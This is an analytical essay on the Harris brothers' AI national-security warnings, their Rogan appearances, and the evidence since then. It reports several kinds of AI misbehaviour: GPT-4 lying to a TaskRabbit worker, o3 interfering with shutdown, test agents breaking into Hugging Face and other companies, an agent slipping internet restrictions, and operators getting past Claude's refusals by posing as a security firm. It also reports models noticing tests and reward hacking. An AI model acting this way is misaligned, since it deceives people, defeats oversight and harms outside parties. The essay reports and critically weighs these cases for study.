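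The brothers wrote their 2025 report to work out how the government could back a secure project to build superintelligence. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. It contains much more about spies and sabotage than about licenses.

In November 2024 they visited a large data center with some of the former soldiers. One told them an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris valued the facility at $2 billion. They removed the details from the public version, which is sensible but means readers can't judge whether the attack would work. They also said the cheapest forms of it would be easy to block.

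TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reported that the brothers thought new sites, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably had the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris feared that companies would build dozens of data centers that they couldn't later make secure enough. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the government still hadn't officially designated data centers as critical infrastructure, a step that triggers federal coordination.

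Other weaknesses were in the supply chain. Harris and Harris said that most substations contain Chinese-made parts that a saboteur could exploit. They also worried about the small controller chips that monitor temperature and power in servers. These chips have deep access to the server and keep running when it is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them, which makes it an attractive target. Harris and Harris expected China to have targeted ASPEED already but reported no evidence of a successful attack.

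Their most damaging claim about a particular lab came from a former OpenAI researcher. He described one flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said managers knew about both and did nothing for months. His account is specific enough to be worrying, but it comes from one anonymous person, who didn't know whether OpenAI had since fixed the flaws.

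Harris and Harris also concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. They cited a former defense official's assessment and argued that if they had heard about security flaws, China probably had too. But they heard because the researcher chose to tell them, and he presumably didn't tell Chinese intelligence. A determined state very likely has an informant in at least one large lab. The evidence that China has penetrated every lab is much weaker, and Harris and Harris said they had no specific information about which Chinese companies received stolen secrets.

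People in security circles cited the findings anyway. *When the world's at stake* (2025), a commentary on the national security site War on the Rocks, compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese and cited Gladstone's report as documenting "significant vulnerabilities". Repeating the report's claims doesn't add evidence for them.

The brothers presented these findings to Rogan's audience on 25 April 2025. In the 2024 episode, they had described government mainly as a referee for competing labs. In the 2025 episode, they spent much more time on Chinese spying and sabotage, and on their view that the United States needed to push back as well as defend itself.

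Their written proposals had changed in the same way. In 2024 they had proposed licenses, compute limits and a treaty. Now they wanted the National Security Agency to work directly with the labs, and the government to share threat intelligence and create a faster, more thorough security clearance system. They also wanted to move sensitive research to new sites far from cities and more of the supply chain to the United States, and they wanted the project to help disrupt similar projects in rival countries.

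The brothers still worried that superintelligence might be impossible to control, and they devoted a chapter to the problem. But they now balanced that worry against what they called an "imperative for speed". The change was probably due partly to politics, since the new administration wanted to beat China and had no interest in licensing AI. The change also suited Gladstone's business with defense agencies.

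### Suspicion of foreign-born researchers

One senior researcher told the Harris brothers that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that a fairly high share of lab employees were Chinese citizens. The brothers say that Chinese intelligence pressures these employees through relatives in China, starting with small punishments and escalating to imprisonment. Former intelligence officers told them that Chinese intelligence also targets ethnic Chinese who are American citizens. The brothers want labs to scrutinize employees' families and travel, monitor their communications and, if necessary, dismiss those who fail background checks.

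This kind of suspicion has already done harm in the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of scientists. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. A lab that drives a talented researcher to a Chinese competitor may lose more know-how than a spy would have taken.

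Most of the people flagged by even a good screening test would be innocent. Suppose 5 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are passing secrets to China, and the test catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 4 spies and about 50 innocent people, so more than 90% of those flagged would be innocent. Testing mainly people with Chinese names would be worse, because the lab would miss spies from other backgrounds.

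Harris and Harris acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been "invaluable" to American technology. They want to expand a program that gives foreign scientists limited access to sensitive work in national laboratories. They also describe researchers with family in China as targets of pressure, which is fairer than treating them as disloyal.

A lab can reduce the risk without asking about anyone's ancestry, by limiting what each employee can copy and watching for unusual transfers. These controls would have been more likely to catch Ding than questions about his relatives, since prosecutors described him as pursuing his own business. They work less well against someone who remembers an idea and repeats it in conversation, so some vetting is defensible for the few people who know the most valuable secrets, but it is hard to justify for a whole workforce.

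### Does talk of China speed up the race?

In 2024 the brothers complained that competition pushed labs to neglect safety. Critics of the national-security argument say warning about a Chinese rival makes this worse, because it gives the labs and the government a reason to hurry. The episode description for *Securing Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the brothers, presents this as a dilemma between getting ahead of China and avoiding the risks of doing so.

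The brothers' best reply is that poor security makes caution pointless. If a rival can copy a model as soon as it exists, a lab that delays release to test it gives up revenue without protecting anyone from a copy released with less care. A lab with a secure six-month lead could spend some of those months on safety. They also think the race had started regardless of what anyone said about it, and they point to China's announced investment of about 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure.

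However, the time a lab gains from better security helps only if the lab uses it to be more cautious. The brothers' own account of competition suggests that it wouldn't, because other American labs would be close behind. Getting labs to use a secure lead over China this way would require something like the brothers' 2024 licensing plan, which they stressed less in 2025.

The proposal to disrupt rival projects is harder to defend. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American crash program to build superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage or a wider conflict. They thought each side's ability to sabotage the other could deter both from seeking dominance. The Harrises want to protect American projects from sabotage while interfering with Chinese ones. That would give Beijing more reason to race in secret and make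 it harder to negotiate the inspections in the Harrises' earlier treaty proposal.

Purely defensive measures don't have this drawback. If an American lab secures its model weights, China loses a chance to steal them but doesn't become less safe. It may benefit if terrorists can't steal them either.

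## Have the warnings about weaponized and uncontrolled AI held up?

A company that guards its weights perfectly can still sell access to someone who misuses the model. The brothers said on the podcast and in their report that they expected people to use AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation, and that they feared later systems might escape their developers' control.

Harris and colleagues gave few dates, but two of their sources gave timeframes, both of which have now passed. They cited these sources to support the claim that AI was creating risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction. In a 2022 post, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he expected AI to make malicious software "extremely bad", probably within one to two years. In Senate testimony in July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within two to three years AI might let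 many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

### Cyberattacks

Clark was at least a year early. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

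By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic had trained Claude not to help with attacks, but the operators got around this by posing as a security firm doing legitimate tests.

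Gladstone had imagined a user typing a single order to bring down the electric grid. The real operation needed a well-funded team that built its own software to direct Claude. The team also had to check Claude's results because they included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries. The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, but people made most of the decisions that mattered.

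Anthropic is also the only source for nearly all of this. It could see what the operators did with Claude but not what they did elsewhere. Security researchers complained that it published no technical traces for others to check. The story embarrassed the company, which is a reason to believe it, but it also advertised how capable Claude was.

Controlled tests provide better evidence of what the models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

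AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that no model had finished before. That simulation involved operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment, so it is closer to the grid attack Gladstone imagined.

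Both simulations were easier than a real attack. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI couldn't say how the model would do against good defenses, but many real organizations have poor ones.

The trend is more worrying than any single score. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow about threefold at the slower rate and about sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models well. On this measure,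 the brothers' bet on scaling looks sound.

The brothers also worried that AI would give dangerous abilities to people who lacked the skill. A state-backed hacking group is weak evidence for that, since it already had skilled hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has better examples, from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, one involved a group of Chinese undergraduates who were mass-producing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

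Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse. It concluded that the dangerous users now differed from the rest in how well they organized AI systems to do the work, not in technical skill. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how common such attacks are or how much damage they add to what ordinary hacking already causes.

Banning accounts works only while attackers need a company's permission to use a good model. AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released in 2025. Gladstone's point that nobody can recall published weights therefore matters more for cyberattacks than it did in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and some have reported large gains. No publicly known AI-run attack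 has crippled a country's infrastructure.

### Biological weapons

According to AISI, leading AI models have scored far above human experts' 38% on a set of biology questions. AISI added that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful as a trained researcher in the lab. Growing cells without contaminating them depends partly on manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with biology lab work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real lab. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

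The participants attempted three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The result counts only weakly against the idea that AI can turn amateurs into virologists, because so few people succeeded in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Specialists and people with good forecasting records had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed.

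Less demanding measures favored AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the main comparison.

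Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial took place almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony, at the early end of his forecast. The models available that summer clearly didn't give amateurs everything they lacked. Those models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

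Anthropic's assessment has become more worrying since then. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it had a commercial reason to report less danger.

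The system card and the trial can both be right because they concern different people. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner often can't tell when a model is wrong or what to ask next. A trained biologist with a lab can do both, and gets more out of the same answers. On this evidence, AI would help a government or a well-funded terrorist group before it helped a lone amateur, though people often describe the risk the other way around.

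WDBO reported that Anthropic had also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This is weak evidence that anyone was trying to make weapons, because much of the same research has medical uses.

### Persuasion

Gladstone warned about large-scale disinformation, among other harms. The best evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in Britain, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

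In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, then rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had weeks of notice, paid time for research, and cash bonuses for doing well.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
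|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

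The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and AI raised an extra 21 pence.

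This confirms that AI can argue better by text than nearly anybody a campaign could hire, but it doesn't show that AI can swing an election. The typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. Talking to a million voters for that long would take about 233,000 hours of their time, and most people don't give strangers 14 minutes. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

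Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so AI companies already have their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the models can decide which positions they argue for. A company with that power is a more plausible mass persuader than a foreign troll farm, and the brothers' focus on hostile states and thieves doesn't cover this risk well.

### Where the stories about loss of control came from

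The brothers told Rogan several stories about AI systems that deceived people or pursued the wrong goal. Most come from public sources, and the original accounts are usually less dramatic than the versions people repeat.

The best-known example comes from the document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, was checking whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had told to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

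A researcher operated the browser for GPT-4 and steered it toward TaskRabbit, though short versions of the story make it sound as if the model devised and carried out the scheme alone. GPT-4 also failed the larger test, because it was bad at copying itself or gathering resources. But the excuse appears to have been its own idea, which supports the brothers' point that a model can deceive someone because doing so helps with a task.

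The story about a model noticing that people were testing its recall is about Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024. Anthropic's testers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a pile of documents on subjects such as programming and start-ups, then asked Claude about pizza. Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that Claude found the sentence and also said somebody might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether Claude was paying attention.

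A simpler explanation than self-awareness is that the sentence really was out of place, and a model that has read a lot about tests and pranks can guess why. It was also a single remark that an employee found striking, so it couldn't show how often models do this. Better evidence came in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated trials, the model remarked that it might be in a test. That is a practical problem for testers whether or not the model is aware of anything.

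The story about the robot hand dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were training AI systems by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The system learned to put the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and people approved.

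The robot was simulated. Training made whatever behavior people approved of more common, and they were judging depth from a flat picture, so the result does not show that the system meant to fool anyone. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. That kind of fix depends on someone noticing the problem, which is harder when the work is a thousand pages of computer code.

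Of the examples, the coin game loses the least accuracy when described aloud. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, reports that the system did run past the coin. It also reports that moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which makes the experiment less frightening.

The "rant mode" story rests on unnamed insiders. The brothers didn't name the engineers who supposedly used the term or the lab said to be training away GPT-4's complaints.

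Part of the story has independent support. In November 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped and wrote something else. "Company", the word in the brothers' story, was one of the most effective words. But the researchers mostly got nonsense and passages the model had memorized from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They didn't describe a mode in which the model complained about suffering.

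The repetition seems to push a model out of the polite conversational style its developers gave it and back to continuing any text it has learned. That could produce a despairing monologue, so the brothers' story is plausible. Nobody has published how often it happened.

### Why would an AI system seek power?

A system that runs past a coin isn't dangerous. The argument that a more capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that many of the same means would be useful to systems with very different goals. These means include staying switched on, acquiring money and computing power, and preventing anyone from changing their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea from around 2008 to 2012.

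Suppose somebody builds a powerful system to prove mathematical theorems. It will prove fewer theorems if someone turns it off, and more if it gets extra computers. If proving theorems is its only goal and it can plan well enough, it has a reason to resist the people who can turn it off, even though it has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to make profits or cure cancer.

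Turner and colleagues, whose paper Gladstone cited, expressed part of this idea mathematically. A small example shows how they could make a claim about "most" goals without saying how likely each goal is. A system can end up in one of three situations, A, B or off, and it can reach A or B only by staying on. There are six ways to assign the scores 1, 2 and 3 to these situations. "Off" gets the top score in two of them, and in the other four the best plan is to stay on.

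If a system can reach *n* situations by staying on and only one by turning off, staying on is best for *n*/(*n* + 1) of the orders, whatever the scores are, as long as they differ. The full theorem applies to systems that move through many situations over time. Roughly, it holds that if one choice keeps open every option that another does and more, the first is at least as good for most ways of shuffling the scores.

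The result depends on how one counts. Someone who listed nine ways of being off (with the work saved, with the work lost, and so on) and only one way of staying on would reach the opposite conclusion. Staying on is also far short of taking over the world. Resisting people is risky, so a weak system that would probably lose has a reason to cooperate, but that reason disappears as the system gets stronger.

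Turner has since warned against applying the theorem to the neural networks that companies train. He and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the mathematics to systems that don't always make the best choice, but this addresses only one of the original paper's limits. Gladstone's executive summary cites the original paper to support a comparison with weapons of mass destruction, but the paper is far too limited to justify it.

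In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's argument. He agreed that even a system with randomly chosen goals would tend to protect those goals and keep its options open. He didn't find the same general tendency toward the other behaviors on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

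Experiments have begun to supply the evidence that the theory lacks. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. A model that developers have trained hard to finish its tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle, which would roughly fit the theory. The drop suggests that a plain instruction can remove most of the problem in current models, but seven failures in a hundred would still be too many in a system that controlled anything important.

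### When AI agents attacked outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into the computers of real companies. The most serious case began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

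METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites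 over the summer.

AISI has measured this kind of overreach in a simulation. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without its usual cyber safeguards, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. If that pattern continues, better models will need stricter limits, as the brothers expected.

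The Hugging Face attack resembles the brothers' warnings in several ways. The agents had a narrow goal, to do well on a test, and went after access that nobody had given them because it helped with that goal. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It also fits Goodhart's law, since the agents studied the scoring system when they were supposed to be doing the task. OpenAI took more than a week to learn what its own agents had done, which makes Gladstone's anonymous story about a lab that tested new agents without monitoring them much easier to believe.

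But OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, as a test of that ability, and they went too far. METR's explanation also doesn't require them to have had lasting ambitions or wanted to avoid being switched off. Gladstone defined loss of control as a system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", and OpenAI did contain its agents once it found out. By that standard, no loss of control has happened yet. The incidents are better evidence that labs can fail to notice and stop unwanted behavior than that an AI system will try to seize power.

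The brothers' prediction to Rogan that competition would keep any lab from slowing down alone held up less well. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September it also halted other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. No law required these steps, but OpenAI took them only after its agents had attacked another company in public view.

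## How did the national-security case land with Rogan and his listeners?

In May 2024 no AI agent was known to have broken into an outside company, so Rogan and his listeners had to judge the warnings mostly by how convincing the brothers sounded. Rogan's reaction is easier to describe than his audience's, because there doesn't seem to be a survey of people who heard the episode.

Rogan's own words are the most direct evidence, but he is only one listener, and a host who wants a good conversation has a reason to go along with his guest. Play counts show how many times people started an episode, but not whether they finished it or agreed with it. Comments are even worse evidence because so few listeners leave them. If two million people play an episode and 6,000 comment, the commenters are 0.3% of the audience, probably the most excited and the most annoyed.

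General surveys of Rogan's audience show its age and politics but not its views on AI. Experiments can show whether a particular way of presenting AI risk changes people's minds, but participants usually read a few sentences rather than listen to a two-and-a-half-hour interview.

### Between the brothers and Marc Andreessen

Rogan was alarmed by much of what the brothers told him. He compared it with what he had heard from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had been on the show in 2023 and was far more hopeful about AI. At the end, Rogan said he didn't know how to feel but was slightly optimistic.

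In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had argued that AI is mathematics and computer code with no wants of its own, so the idea of it deciding to kill people is a mistake. The brothers had an answer to this in the coin game, where a system pursued the wrong goal without wanting anything. Andreessen made a better argument about regulation, warning that sincere safety campaigners would end up helping large companies, which like rules that keep out smaller competitors.

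He also made a national-security argument, but for the opposite policy. In his essay, he argued that the greatest risk is that China comes to dominate AI, so American companies should build it as fast as they can. The brothers were also worried about China, but they concluded that the labs needed licenses and better security. A listener who came away worried about China could have sided with either side. They disagree about whether American labs can keep their lead without guarding their models, and whether the most capable systems will do what their owners want, and appealing to national security doesn't settle either question.

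Rogan's mild optimism is hard to interpret. The brothers had turned hopeful toward the end, so he may have been following them. He had also heard two confident, incompatible accounts from people who knew far more about AI than he did, so it was reasonable for him to be unsure. Still, his optimism suggests that one long conversation didn't fully persuade him.

Rogan has kept listening to both sides. The brothers returned in April 2025, and Andreessen returned in May 2026. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen's firm summarized his argument that AI adds to people's abilities more than it replaces them and will have an overwhelmingly positive effect in the long run. The firm invests heavily in AI companies, so he has at least as much at stake as Gladstone does.

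### Asking a distrustful host to trust a regulator

The brothers' proposed remedy was the hardest part of their case to make on this show. They wanted a new federal agency that could decide which AI models a company may build, and Rogan distrusts the federal government.

The conversation turned to the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk gave to several journalists after he bought Twitter in 2022. The documents showed, among other things, that FBI staff had regularly sent the company lists of accounts they thought broke its rules. Twitter acted on some of these reports and declined to act on others. Rogan's argument seems to have been that if officials pressured a social media company about what people could post, they might pressure an AI company about what its chatbot could say.

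A licensing agency would make that easier. A company that needs permission for its next model has a strong reason to do small favors for the officials who grant it, even if nobody mentions the license. The best reply is that the FBI's contacts with Twitter were informal and mostly hidden, whereas Congress can write a licensing law that limits officials to questions of theft, weapons and control, and lets companies challenge them in court. Such a law would reduce the danger but not remove it, because officials could still ask for favors in phone calls that nobody reports.

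They also talked about government as the "DMV", the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for long lines and indifferent service. The brothers said that regulatory agencies "suck", but praised some elite national-security officials they had met, without naming them.

This was probably the best way to talk to Rogan's audience, since it let the brothers agree with the complaint and still ask for government action. It also fits their own experience in 2021, when several officials told them AI risk was another department's job before one office took it up. But the elite intelligence officers they admired, who can help a lab find a spy, aren't the officials they needed to run a licensing agency. Those officials would do work much closer to the DMV's, reading applications, applying the same standard to each and answering letters from lawyers.

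The regulator would also have trouble hiring. The general federal pay scale stopped at $191,900 in 2024, and frontier labs paid experienced researchers several times that. Congress can exempt an agency from the scale, and some able people take a pay cut to work for the government, but a regulator that depends on them would struggle when they leave.

The brothers could reply that the alternative to a mediocre regulator is no regulator at all, with each lab deciding alone how much safety work it can manage. The strength of that reply depends on what a bad regulator would do. One that merely wasted companies' time might still be worth having, but one that approved dangerous models because the paperwork was in order, and led everyone to think somebody had checked them, could be worse than none.

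Secrecy adds to the problem. Gladstone's sources were anonymous, the brothers didn't name the officials they mentioned on the podcast, and their plan would have the government classify some of the research it paid for. People who trust the security services accept this as normal. But Rogan had twice interviewed Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records, and listeners who admired Snowden might reasonably have wanted to see more evidence. The brothers' later proposal that the agency work more closely with the labs would have given those listeners a reason for suspicion.

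### The warning and the agency in conservative media

Coverage in two conservative outlets had already shown how the same division might appear on the right. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* presented Gladstone's report in March 2024 much as Gladstone would have wanted. It opened with the risk of extinction, repeated the comparison with nuclear weapons, and quoted the report on the "clear and urgent need" for the government to intervene. It then listed the proposed agency, the limits on computing power and the possible ban on publishing model weights without quoting anyone who opposed them.

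Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels*, a column on a conservative opinion site, drew on the Fox Business story. The columnist was much less comfortable with the remedy. He thought the report "merits attention" and that somebody should look into the danger, but he couldn't remember a new federal agency solving much. He wrote of the people in Washington who would run this one, "I wouldn't trust three-quarters of them to manage a lemonade stand".

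He was just as doubtful about the plan to extend the safeguards to other countries. He argued that China and Russia would ignore them if they thought AI would give them an advantage, so the United States would only be holding itself back. He was using Gladstone's national-security argument against its own plan. The chip controls were meant to address this objection, since they restrict China without needing its agreement, but the column didn't discuss them. The Fox Business story mentioned them in one sentence at the end.

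Hot Air's columnist also wondered whether AI would turn out like the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. Very little happened, but American companies and government bodies had spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem beforehand, so the lack of failures doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary.

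These are only two articles, and both rest on TIME's story, so they aren't much of a sample of conservative opinion. Still, they suggest that conservative media readily took up the threat to national security and that their readers were more likely to object to the new agency.

By the autumn of 2026 the right was openly split. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, the columnist Rikki Schlott called concern about AI valid and popular but said she was suspicious of sudden populist enthusiasm for regulating it. She had moderated a conversation between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who is optimistic about AI. Both wanted some regulation, but Etzioni said he was terrified of what politicians would do with a subject they didn't understand, especially when other people were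 stoking the fear.

Tegmark had just hosted a conference whose guests included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Both men are critical of large technology companies. People like them can reach Gladstone's conclusion because they distrust the labs more than they distrust a regulator, whereas the brothers reached it through concerns about national security.

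### What Rogan said later

Rogan came out against leaving AI unregulated about a year after the first episode. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Rogan was dismayed by the clause when he discussed it with the filmmaker and podcaster Jesse Michels in an episode released on 3 June.

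According to Shortform's *#2331* (2025), a summary of that conversation, Michels suggested that a panel of experts review important AI breakthroughs, and Rogan raised the ten-year ban as a concern. The summary gets several names wrong elsewhere, so it is unreliable for Rogan's exact words, but his objection to the ban is clear enough.

There is little evidence connecting this to the brothers' second appearance on the show, less than six weeks earlier. Shortform reports that Rogan described an AI system that left notes for future versions of itself, and another that began copying itself elsewhere when told it would be shut down. The detail about the notes closely matches a test result that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4 model on 22 May 2025, four weeks after the brothers' visit, so Rogan was evidently getting AI news from other sources too.

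Other people with no known link to Gladstone reacted in the same way that week. On the day of Rogan's episode, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that she would have voted against the bill had she known about the clause (Poynter, 2025). Four days later, the comedian Theo Von, who has a similar podcast, told Vice President JD Vance that the clause was "really sketchy" (Media Matters, *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Vance replied that he could "go both ways", because he didn't want California's progressive rules to control AI, and that he doubted the clause would survive.

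*Budget Bill's Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States' Ire* (Adams, 2025), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that some Republican state officials were also alarmed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was so broad that Rogan would very likely have disliked the ban even if he had never met the Harrises.

Opposing the ban also doesn't mean supporting Gladstone's plan. The clause would have had Washington forbid the states to act, so someone who distrusts Washington could object to both the clause and a federal licensing agency for the same reason. Rogan's position in June 2025 was as compatible with leaving the matter to Texas, where he lives, as it was with Gladstone's plan.

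Rogan didn't trust the companies either. Burch (2025), in *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI's Sam Altman Comes Across Like He's Running for President*, reported his complaint that "odd people" run the leading AI companies. Rogan said that interviewing Altman in 2023 had been like talking to a politician in the middle of a presidential campaign. He therefore needed little persuading when the brothers said that nobody should take the labs' assurances at face value.

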